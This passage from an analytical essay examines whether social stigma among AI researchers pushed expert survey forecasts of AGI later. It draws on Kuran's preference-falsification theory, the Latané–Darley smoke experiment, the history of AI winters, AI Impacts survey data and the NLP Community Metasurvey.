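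People can avoid a question for reasons other than stigma. Estimating the date of AGI did nothing for most researchers' papers or grant applications, and few people spend time on questions their work never raises. Stigma contributed to this avoidance only if researchers would have thought more about the subject had it been respectable. That is difficult to show, because people who never considered a question usually can't say why they didn't.

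### Learning from colleagues who hold back

An honest, thoughtful and unafraid researcher can still forecast too late a date if she takes her colleagues' public statements at face value. Bac's *Opinion Expressions under Social Sanctions* models how people choose whether to voice opinions that others may punish, when silence also has a downside. In an extension of the model, opinions that nobody voices gradually die out, while publicly expressed ones win new followers. According to a review of Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, Kuran thinks public pressure can change private preferences.

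Extending the earlier formula shows how the error builds. Suppose everyone's own evidence points to 20 years, but established researchers shade their public answers to 30. A newcomer gives equal weight to her own evidence and to what she hears, so she sincerely believes 25. In public, she shades that toward the norm of 50 and says about 33. The next newcomers hear 33, come to believe about 27, and say about 34. If this continues, private beliefs settle at 27.5 years and public statements at 35.

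If researchers in this field had felt free to speak and had learned from each other's honest forecasts, they would all have stayed at 20 years. A perfectly anonymous survey would instead find an average of 27.5 years. Anonymity would remove the shading but leave 7.5 years of the 15-year error, because by then researchers would believe it.

The process depends on the newcomers not realizing that others are shading their answers. If they knew the formula, they could work backward from the public figure of 30 to the private figure of 20. Psychologists call this kind of misunderstanding pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt a view but each believes the others accept it. For example, college students who are privately uneasy about heavy drinking can take their classmates' drinking as a sign that everyone else is comfortable with it.

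Pluralistic ignorance distorts forecasts when a researcher treats her colleagues' apparent agreement as evidence and moves her own forecast toward it. Without that adjustment, she could expect AGI in 20 years, wrongly think that all her colleagues expected it in 50, and still give 20 on an anonymous form.

### The smoke-filled room

The experiment in Yudkowsky's essay is a classic demonstration that people take cues from one another's calm. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. According to Yudkowsky's earlier post *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the student reported it only 10% of the time.

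The difference is larger than it first appears, because if each member of a group of three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so 98% of the time. But the experiment included only eight groups of three. In five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it grew thick enough to make them cough.

Yudkowsky argued that people in this situation think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried about looking foolish in front of people who seem calm. As evidence, he pointed out that people readily leave a building when a fire alarm sounds, although he considers an alarm a weaker sign of fire than smoke under a door. He expected AI researchers to keep feeling "uncertain" in the same way until AGI was very close.

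The students' later explanations fit this better than they fit deliberate hiding. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided that it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Students who were alone typically noticed the smoke in under five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20. If AI researchers resembled these students, they sincerely believed that advanced AI was far off, and an anonymous survey would have recorded that belief.

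Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky's essay in a long post on the AI Impacts site (Grace, 2021). She tentatively accepted what she called the "fear shame" hypothesis, that people act less cautiously because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. But she expected the result to be "a slower ratcheting of concern and action (but way more than none)" rather than paralysis.

She argued in part that people don't need an alarm to get past the embarrassment of voicing concern. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even while a smoke alarm rang. She thought concern about the ozone layer and genetic engineering had grown without any single event that made worrying acceptable. People make a tentative remark, see how others take it, and say a little more next time. Each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next, and so does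 evidence that people can point to. For example, she thought it was easier to ask whether someone had seen GPT-3, an early large language model, than to say that AI seems scary.

Grace also doubted that the experiment showed people hiding fear. Two calm companions are some evidence that smoke is harmless, as it was in this case, so a group might reasonably react less than someone alone. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, people who heard what sounded like a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too. Fear of looking foolish does not easily explain that, because nobody could see how they reacted. Grace felt a similar paralysis in situations that involved no danger, such as wearing a cape in public. She suspected that people are mostly reluctant to stand out, although she guessed that the pressure against showing fear was somewhat stronger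 than the pressure toward it.

If Grace is right, social pressure would mostly have pushed AGI forecasts toward whatever date was ordinary, delaying changes of opinion without preventing them. The survey dates don't settle whether that happened. The HLMI date moved from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and whether that reflects a real change of opinion depends on how forecasters reasoned. A forecaster who thought HLMI was equally likely to arrive in any year would have kept saying "45 years" if she had learned nothing, which would have moved her date to 2067, so an answer of 2060 meant she had changed her mind. A forecaster who thought she knew how much work remained would have stayed at 2061 if she had learned nothing, so for her 2060 was almost no change.

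The experiment also differs greatly from a survey of experts. It measured whether students reported smoke within minutes, not how likely they thought a fire was. It makes it plausible that calm colleagues can suppress a reaction to ambiguous evidence, but it gives no way to estimate how many years that might add to a forecast.

### Telling the routes apart

Kuran's theory is most distinctive in what it implies about change over time. Suppose ten researchers all privately expect AGI within 20 years, and each will say so once enough others have. One will speak even if nobody else has, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need three others, four others and so on up to nine. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. He speaks second, the other speaks third, and soon all ten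 have spoken. Ten researchers now openly expect AGI within 20 years instead of one, although nobody's private forecast has changed.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* applied this reasoning to the East European revolutions of 1989. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Once enough of them lost their fear, open opposition could grow explosively.

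If many researchers suddenly gave early dates for AGI, they could have been hiding those views, or they could have changed their minds after learning something important. A large shift after a minor event would suggest hidden beliefs, and Kuran described revolutions as starting this way. The release of a much better AI model is a major event, so a shift that followed one could be an ordinary change of mind. Kuran also warned that after a revolution almost any writer can find grievances to explain it, and anyone explaining old forecasts in hindsight faces the same temptation.

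The table lists what we would expect to see if each route were the main cause of late dates. "Outsiders" are people with similar knowledge who have no standing in AI research to lose.

| Route | Effect of anonymity | Outsiders | AGI questions and narrow tasks | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreporting | Dates become earlier | Earlier dates than insiders give | Late on AGI, little error on narrow tasks | Sudden shift once the penalty eases, even without new evidence |
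| Missing people | None for those who have left; it may persuade some others to answer | Earlier dates among those who left or declined | Late on both only if the missing people also expected faster progress on narrow tasks | Gradual shift as membership changes, with individuals' answers steady |
| Avoidance | Little or none | Earlier dates among people who have studied the question | Late and inconsistent on AGI, better on tasks close to respondents' own work | Shift once people have a reason to think about AGI |
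| Learning from censored colleagues | Partial: removes shading but not sincere error | Earlier dates, unless they rely on insiders' opinions | Late mainly on AGI | Gradual shift as people speak more freely and others learn from them |

Comparing anonymous and public forecasts is the clearest way to separate misreporting from the other routes. Even if the two matched, stigma could have made both later. This makes the broader claim harder to disprove, and it means supporters who rely on avoidance or censored learning need evidence of those processes, not just late dates and a plausible reason for them.

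Comparisons with outsiders are harder to interpret. Outsiders usually know less about AI, so their dates may differ from the experts' for reasons unrelated to social pressure. Those who know little may also copy the experts' published dates, in which case agreement between the two groups would not show that the experts were unbiased.

### Errors on narrow tasks

The clearest forecasting errors so far are on tasks like writing a decent school essay, including the five milestones that ChatGPT met within months of the 2022 survey. Researchers had little reason to fear predicting that a program would soon do these tasks, even if they faced a penalty for talking about AGI.

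Stigma could explain these errors only if it spread from AGI to narrower subjects. Predicting rapid progress in language models might have sounded like siding with people who expected those models to lead to AGI. Researchers who avoided asking where the field was heading might also have missed how soon AI would be able to write essays. Or the sample might have been missing the people who expected both AGI and better language models soon.

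In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, milestone dates did not correlate significantly with HLMI dates, which gives some reason to doubt the last possibility. If people with early HLMI dates did not tend to give early milestone dates, losing them from the sample would not have moved the forecast milestone dates much later. The result is weaker evidence against the other two possibilities, because pressure that affected everyone about equally could have pushed both kinds of date later without creating a correlation between them.

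The simpler explanation is that something other than stigma made the language forecasts too late. Researchers might not have followed how quickly the largest models were improving, for instance, or might have expected the improvement to stop. Either mistake would probably have made their AGI forecasts too late as well. Stigma would then account only for any further delay in the AGI dates, which nobody can measure directly until AGI arrives or those dates pass.

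## Whether early dates were penalized more than rewarded

Stigma could have made forecasts later only if researchers expected an early date to hurt their reputations more than it helped, compared with a late date. A researcher who finds all talk of AGI embarrassing has a reason to avoid the subject, but once she has to give a year in a survey, embarrassment alone gives her no reason to write 2060 instead of 2030.

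### The memory of AI winters

AI winters are periods when funding and interest collapse after researchers have promised too much. Some histories date the first one to around 1973, though others differ, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed decades of AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Around then, DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding, and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

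After that, Muehlhauser found, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Only three of the published predictions he examined were made between 1971 and 1992, although the compilers may have missed others that were harder to find.

Money returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task, and older researchers worried that it would disappear again. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a panel they held in 1984. The moderator, Drew McDermott, urged the field to prevent one "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public." If one person's failed promise could cost everyone their grants, researchers had a reason to discourage early dates largely regardless of their accuracy.

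Sponsors also steered researchers away from general intelligence as a goal. Nilsson (2010), who helped build the field, recalls in his history of AI that when he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential funders asked what exactly the robot was going to do. He thought concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on some AI researchers, a remark the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014).

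AI researchers were still cautious when AI Impacts ran its first survey. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) tried to explain why his fellow researchers would not engage with Bostrom's warnings about machines far more capable than people. A magazine published a version of the essay on May 4, 2016, the day after the survey opened. Conitzer wrote that AI researchers had fought hard for scientific respect, against outside prejudice and the field's own careless early claims, and now avoided anything that looked like "unsubstantiated hype."

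He added that many machine learning researchers had stopped wanting people to think of them as AI researchers. A history column in Communications of the ACM similarly says that, until recently, people were more likely to call neural networks "machine learning" than "AI." The 2016 survey went to machine learning authors, so it sampled a part of the field that had tried to distance itself from AI's reputation.

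But researchers who lived through the winters also had good reason to move their dates back, because they had watched programs that did well on toy problems fail on real ones. Conitzer gives similar reasons for researchers' doubts in 2016. They thought that several necessary components were still missing. They had also learned to assume after each success that the hard problems lay elsewhere, because chess had once seemed a great test of intelligence, but computers came to win at it with special-purpose methods that solved little else.

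Conitzer did not think this justified confidence in late dates. Most researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it produced impressive results, and he concluded that even very short-term predictions about AI could be badly wrong.

### How colleagues received talk of AGI

Bostrom had spoken at a major AI conference in Phoenix earlier in 2016. Afterward, Conitzer saw researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that the subject made this unavoidable.

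This looks like stigma, and Conitzer described it within months of the event. But Bostrom was an outsider, and his subject was what superintelligent machines might do to humanity, whenever they arrived. An AI researcher in the audience could have concluded that worrying about superintelligence was unwise and still have learned nothing about which HLMI date was safest to give.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has given the most direct recollection of how people reacted to a specific date. In 2011 he publicly gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, had "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction." Both had changed their minds earlier that year. Legg also used to ask job applicants how soon AGI could arrive to see their reaction, because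 many people found such talk "completely bonkers."

So at least two of the field's most respected members found a 50% date of 2028 outlandish. They may not have thought less of Legg for it, since people can call a forecast crazy simply because they disagree with it. Legg remained chief scientist of a leading AI lab throughout. He was also looking back after events had made his forecast look good.

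*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who joined the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013, describes the same years from a student's side. Shortly before joining, the researcher had taken a course on neural networks that shortened their own timeline from a century or more to a couple of decades. Over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen once AI became superhuman. The new student said it would "eat the earth," and the others looked at the student as if this were crazy. They also seemed not to have thought much about the question.

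Later, when Bostrom's book was in the news, Bengio told the group that people worried about AI because they read too much science fiction. The student disagreed by email, which started a thread of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. The author remembers nearly everyone in those years openly mocking the prediction that AI would kill people, but not the expectation that AI would arrive within decades. A labmate had raised superhuman AI as an ordinary thing to wonder about over drinks. Avoidance explains this scene better than fear, because the labmates had not formed a view they could have been hiding.

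Sam Altman remembers a stricter taboo. OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, announced from the beginning that it was pursuing AGI. In an interview for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, he says this was when "in the field you weren't allowed to say that." A founder has some reason to remember his company's plan as forbidden, and the taboo he describes was on pursuing AGI rather than on predicting it would arrive early. Still, a researcher who gave an early date might reasonably have expected colleagues to associate her with people pursuing AGI.

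### What researchers thought the public got wrong

The 2016 survey contains some evidence from a much larger group. AI Impacts asked some respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 118 people who responded, 74 described at least one. Thirteen of those 74 (18%) wrote that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and two (3%) wrote that people overestimate it.

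Other answers were similar. Nine people wrote that the public underestimates how far AI is from handling general, open-ended tasks, and ten wrote that the public overestimates AI's current abilities in some other way. AI Impacts counted some answers under more than one heading, so between 13 and 32 of the 74 thought the public gave AI too much credit in at least one of these ways.

The wording of the question probably produced much of this imbalance. Respondents were asked about misunderstandings behind people's *concerns*, and someone who wrongly thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to be concerned. A respondent who thought the public made both mistakes equally often would still have had more reason to mention the one that causes alarm.

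Even so, the answers suggest a norm against early dates. Many researchers regarded early dates as a typical layperson's mistake, and hardly anyone described late dates that way, so giving a later date was a way to sound like an expert.

They are not evidence of punishment, however. The respondents were describing the public, and nobody asked them how they would treat a colleague who gave an early date. They may also have just been reporting their own beliefs. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2061 has to think that people who expect it in ten years are underestimating how long it will take, but she doesn't have to look down on them.

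### Rewards for early dates

The field has not always frowned on early dates. Muehlhauser documents that some of its most celebrated members gave them freely in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too soon. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he was predicting a machine that could outthink anyone by about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

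Later accounts have exaggerated how optimistic forecasts were in this period. The most notorious comes from a 1970 magazine article that quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have been less motivated to publish their views, so the famous quotations could come from an unusually confident minority.

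Skeptics faced social penalties in those years. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, published an attack on the field's methods in 1965 that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Dreyfus later recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him. His tone made matters worse, and he criticized the field's methods more than its predicted dates. But the episode makes it hard to argue that AI researchers have always punished optimism.

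Funding gave researchers a reason to exaggerate. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." This complicates the argument that the AI winters, when funding fell, led experts to forecast later dates.

In 2019 a critic writing on the forum LessWrong argued that such incentives were still making AI timelines too short. Project leaders have to promise large results to justify large grants. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Fear of a rival can also help raise money. After Japan announced a program to build intelligent computers in the early 1980s, a few American computer scientists privately admitted that some of their colleagues had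 overstated the threat to win government support. The critic also thought that AI researchers treated skeptics badly, citing the hostile replies to the psychologist Gary Marcus when he wrote about the limits of deep learning.

These examples show that ambitious promises can bring in money, but none involves a researcher who gained standing among colleagues by giving an early date for AGI. The replies to Marcus don't show a penalty for late dates either. Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, answered that he and others had long been pointing out the same limits. He complained that Marcus offered criticism and no solutions.

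Several readers disagreed with the critic for similar reasons. One pointed out that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all said publicly that AGI was far off, and that researchers who remembered the AI winters saw long timelines as the more scientific view. Another noticed that researchers could get most of the rewards without predicting an early date, by saying that AGI was very distant but that narrower AI would transform the economy. That made their work sound important without committing them to a prediction that could soon embarrass them. The critic conceded that there was also pressure toward mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines.

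One reason AI Impacts expected dates to be too early is that optimists are more likely to go into AI research. This effect doesn't depend on money or approval, and it should be strongest among AGI researchers because the greatest optimists are more likely to specialize in AGI.

In a collection of published predictions, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher who worked on something else. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though the sample for this comparison was small and ambiguous. Because AI and AGI researchers had made most of the known predictions, AI Impacts concluded that the predictions as a whole were probably decades too early.

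AI Impacts acknowledged that AGI researchers might give earlier dates than other AI researchers because they know more about AGI. Stigma could also produce the two-decade gap between the groups. If most of the field looked down on AGI research, only people confident of early success would have put up with that, while everyone else had a reason to avoid AGI research and give late dates. The gap alone doesn't show whether the AGI researchers' dates were too early or the other researchers' dates were too late.

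Selection for optimism could cancel out the effect of stigma on the average forecast without rewarding anyone for giving an early date. A survey's average could then be about right even if each researcher in it still expected to lose respect for doing so.

### The balance for different forecasters

Whether an early date helped or hurt a forecaster depended on whose approval they needed. People who founded or joined AGI companies had to persuade investors and recruits that AGI was achievable, and an early date helped. Legg's interviews show how such a company could end up with employees who were comfortable with short timelines, whatever academics thought.

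People working on the dangers of AI might have been ridiculed for an early forecast at a machine learning conference before 2020, but the same forecast made their work look urgent to donors and other safety researchers. One reader of the 2019 post argued that nonprofits and universities have even more to gain than businesses from calling a new technology dangerous.

Most of the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed were in neither group. Most of the 2016 respondents worked in universities, where, according to Conitzer, researchers earn respect through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem. Predicting an early date for AGI did not help a paper like that, and it risked making researchers sound like the people their field had spent decades trying not to resemble. The field's leaders freely gave late dates in public, which suggests that late dates carried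 no such risk. Most of these respondents probably did face more penalty than reward for giving early dates.

The penalty for early dates may not have been strong. The people who remember ridicule had mostly said something more provocative than a date, such as that AI would destroy humanity. The 2016 respondents gave widely varying HLMI forecasts, yet AI Impacts found that more than half of those asked thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher. Respondents who thought their dates were ordinary had no reason to fear the reaction to them, but those with the earliest dates may have been among the minority who knew they stood out.

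The pressure may also have varied by country. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a combined HLMI date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If memory of the AI winters was pushing dates later, the effect should be strongest where funding was cut most, and the later North American dates fit that. But the two groups could differ in many other ways, including how people around them felt about technology, and Japan had its own expensive disappointment when its program for intelligent computers failed.

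Nearly all of this evidence describes the field between about 2011 and 2016. By the summer of 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind, both well funded, had been openly pursuing AGI for years, so a researcher who gave an early date was not alone. The evidence for a net penalty is therefore stronger for the 2016 survey than for the 2022 survey. Yet the 2016 survey's milestone forecasts showed no general lean toward late dates, while the 2022 survey's forecasts about language were years too late.

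## Whether the pressure reached anonymous surveys

University researchers in 2016 probably had more to lose than to gain by telling colleagues that AGI was near, but the colleagues never saw the researchers' survey answers. The stigma claim's third premise is that this social pressure affected the answers anyway.

### How private the answers were

The organizers promised confidentiality in 2016 and anonymized results in 2023, both slightly less than full anonymity. In 2023 Grace and colleagues sent each researcher a private link and paid respondents through an outside company, so a wary respondent might have suspected that the organizers could match names to answers. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," but they linked to earlier rounds, so anyone who clicked could find out what the survey was about.

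Respondents would have had little reason, though, to give a later date out of worry about what the organizers would think of them. People who run a survey on human-level AI are unlikely to look down on someone for expecting it soon.

The safeguards are least clear for 2022, the round with the worst language forecasts. The paper by Grace and colleagues covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds but describes the promise of anonymity and the vague emails only for 2023. Respondents in 2022 probably got similar assurances, because the two surveys were very similar.

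Respondents could also have skipped questions they found embarrassing, but skipping was rare. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. They most often skipped one version of the question about when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, which 90% answered. In 2022, 73% of respondents (536 of 738) finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023.

Deliberate misreporting is therefore unlikely to explain the late dates. Anonymity does much less to rule out other ways stigma could have biased the results. Some people may be missing from the surveys, some may have avoided the question, and some may have sincerely believed late dates they learned from colleagues who were holding back their own views.

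### Who did not answer

Roughly four in five of the researchers invited to each round did not respond. In 2016, the non-respondents whom the team looked up averaged 11.1 years in the field and about 4,500 citations, compared with 8.6 years and 2,700 citations for respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, although they are too large to be due to chance. The differences probably didn't affect the HLMI date much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates respondents gave.

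For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This matters for the stigma claim because an early date was easier to defend in industry, where some companies were openly pursuing AGI.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect was still small. Suppose 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, in which case about 18% of respondents would have. With a 15% response rate, about 28% of everyone invited would have worked in industry. If those researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, weighting them by their share of everyone invited would move the average date by only about one year.

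A broader range of specialists also gave late dates. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked AI experts and roboticists almost the same question that the 2016 survey had asked authors at two machine learning conferences. The median dates were 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, while the comparable figure from the 2016 survey was 2057. The late dates are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of the 2016 sample, but a norm shared across the field could have affected all three groups.

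Public records may not show whether a researcher ignored the survey because she thought AGI was a silly subject or because she was busy building it.

### How much respondents had thought about HLMI

If researchers avoided the subject, many respondents should have given it little thought before the survey. When asked in 2016, a third said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive, 28% a moderate amount, and 39% "a lot" or "a great deal." So a large minority may have formed their forecasts on the spot, but most said they had given the question at least a moderate amount of thought.

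The share of respondents at the top of the scale for how much they had thought about AI timelines was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. If stigma had been the main reason researchers didn't think hard about timelines, that share might have grown as the subject became respectable. Perhaps few people ever think a great deal about a question outside their own work.

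A better test would be whether people who had thought more gave earlier dates, but the result would be hard to interpret. A similar comparison on extinction risk has the same problem. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking may have raised their estimates, but people who were already worried also had more reason to think about it.

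### What researchers believed about one another

Pluralistic ignorance could have pushed the forecasts later only if researchers who expected AGI early thought their view was rarer than it was.

In 2016, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence. More than half said "not much," although their dates varied widely. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 44% of 671 respondents said "not much," 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot."

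This is nearly the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think they are alone in their view. Many of these people wrongly thought their colleagues agreed with them.

The question is too coarse to settle the matter because it did not ask whether respondents thought their own dates were earlier or later than normal. "Not much" can also be a sensible answer for someone who is very uncertain. In the half of the 2016 sample that gave years, the median answers were 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. Someone with a range that wide could think that a colleague who said 60 years broadly agreed with them.

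The 10% who said "a lot" in 2023 should include both people who knew that their early dates were unpopular and people who thought HLMI was centuries away. The team has published the anonymized answers, so anyone could check which kind of respondent was more common among those who received both questions.

Answers about the dangers of AI look more like pluralistic ignorance. In 2022, 59% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 48% put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Since those figures add up to more than 100%, some researchers probably held both views.

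Researchers can consistently hold both views if they think the public worries about the wrong things. Still, the answers suggest how researchers in a field could share much of a concern while treating it as a layperson's mistake. The answers don't show that the same thing happened with timeline forecasts.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured these misjudgments directly in a neighboring field. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, in May and June 2022. The survey overlapped with the AI Impacts survey that summer, and its respondents specialized in the kind of task that AI Impacts' respondents misjudged most badly.

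The team asked people whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each statement. There was no neutral option, but respondents could say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. Respondents also predicted what share of NLP researchers would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the predictions, the team used the midpoint of each range. The idea of asking for predictions came from a survey of philosophers whose organizers suspected that a field's received wisdom might reflect only what people think most of their colleagues believe.

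The survey targeted the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues within three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 belonged to that group, which is about 5% of the target group. Respondents were not a random sample, since more of them heard about the survey on Twitter than anywhere else, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. About three-quarters were academics.

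Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the field should adopt. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Among those who considered AGI a priority, 74% saw recent models as steps toward it, compared with 37% of those who didn't consider it one.

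The table compares actual agreement with the average predictions, which come from a shorter conference paper with the same title by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023). The last statement does not mention AGI but is closely related to it.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted | Error in prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 |
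| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, this century | 73% | 57% | −16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, this century | 36% | 37% | +1 |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |

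The predictions in the first two rows were almost exactly right. They would have been much too low if researchers had privately taken AGI seriously while believing that their colleagues dismissed it. Michael and colleagues call AGI a "known controversy," meaning that researchers were divided over it and knew they were.

That accuracy is limited evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views, because someone with no idea would probably choose the middle range and be nearly right about any evenly divided question. The team had also looked for such questions. One of the organizers explains in the comments on their forum post, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, that people who tested early versions pushed the wording toward framings they saw as controversial. The catastrophe item is better evidence of knowledge, since only 36% agreed and the average prediction was still within a point of that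 figure.

Respondents tended to guess too close to the middle whenever a statement was popular, so the gap on the Industrial Revolution item needs no special explanation involving AGI. That item looks like pluralistic ignorance because 73% agreed with it and the average prediction was 57%, but respondents made errors of the same size about subjects that had little to do with AGI. For example, 74% agreed that ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress, and the average prediction was 59%.

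Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. On average, they overestimated by 30 points the share who thought bigger models would be enough, which runs against the stigma claim. Doubters outnumbered believers by about five to one, but the average respondent expected a nearly even split. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most of the field thought. If researchers moved their own forecasts toward what they thought was the common view, this mistake would have made their dates earlier.

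The survey has important limits as evidence about AI timelines. It did not ask for dates, and someone could consider AGI a priority while expecting it in 2100. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Across all the questions, individual predictions typically missed by about 20 points, so people who took AGI seriously may have underestimated how many researchers shared their view, while skeptics overestimated that number. And by 2022 researchers had seen GPT-3 and its successors, so their awareness of the controversy then is weak evidence of what researchers believed about each other in 2016.

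### Researchers who studied in Asia

Different norms about AGI could explain why, in 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America gave forecasts for HLMI that were 44 years apart. Grace and colleagues used the location of each respondent's undergraduate university as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of those who had studied in Asia had since moved elsewhere.

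Gender, citations, seniority and question format do not explain the gap. After Grace and colleagues adjusted for all four, their estimate still implied that North Americans expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long.

Suppose stigma caused the whole gap and did not affect anyone who had studied in Asia. Without stigma, every respondent would then have answered as that group did, and the headline date in 2016 would have been 2046 instead of 2061. These assumptions favor the stigma explanation, so the regional difference accounts for a delay of at most 15 years.

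The generous reading is hard to reconcile with the other forecasts. Stigma attached to AGI should have produced a large gap for HLMI and a small one for ordinary jobs. The table shows how many years from 2016 each group expected each milestone to take.

| Forecast | North America | Asia | Gap in years | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 74 | 30 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Full automation of labor | 168.6 | 104.2 | 64.4 | 1.6 |
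| AI researcher | 123.6 | 109.0 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Surgeon | 41.0 | 31.4 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Retail salesperson | 20.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Truck driver | 10.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The gaps between the two groups fit stigma well when measured in years but not as ratios, which are the fairer comparison because distant forecasts leave more room for disagreement. In years, there was almost no gap for truck drivers and a very large one for HLMI and full automation. But North Americans expected automating a retail salesperson to take twice as long as the other group did, although predicting automated shops carries no risk of ridicule, and the two groups nearly agreed about AI researchers, whose work is much closer to AGI. These job figures are noisy, since only 97 people from all regions answered the full automation question.

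In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else combined, according to Grace and colleagues. This gap isn't directly comparable to the earlier 44-year gap, which was between Asia and North America alone, with Europeans giving dates in between. HLMI forecasts had also become much earlier overall by 2023, which would reduce a gap measured in years even if the ratio between the groups' timelines stayed the same.

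The difference between Asia and North America was statistically significant in all three rounds, so it is probably real. People in the two regions may have grown up with different expectations about technology, or the students who went on to publish at these conferences may have been unusual in different ways in each region. Norms could also have pushed forecasts earlier rather than later, if enthusiasm for AI made late dates unfashionable in parts of Asia.

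Researchers who studied in Asia and now work in North America could help separate these explanations. If they forecast the same dates as their current colleagues, local professional norms become a more plausible explanation, although they could also be learning from those colleagues. If they answer like people who stayed in Asia, something from earlier in their lives probably matters more.

### Comparing named and anonymous forecasts

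If stigma led researchers to give later dates in public, signed forecasts should be later than anonymous ones. The signed forecasts that Grace and colleagues mention don't show this. They come from Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who are both known for their work on AI risk. Cotra published a median date of 2040 in 2022, and Karnofsky published one of 2060 in 2021. The date in the anonymous 2022 survey was also 2060.

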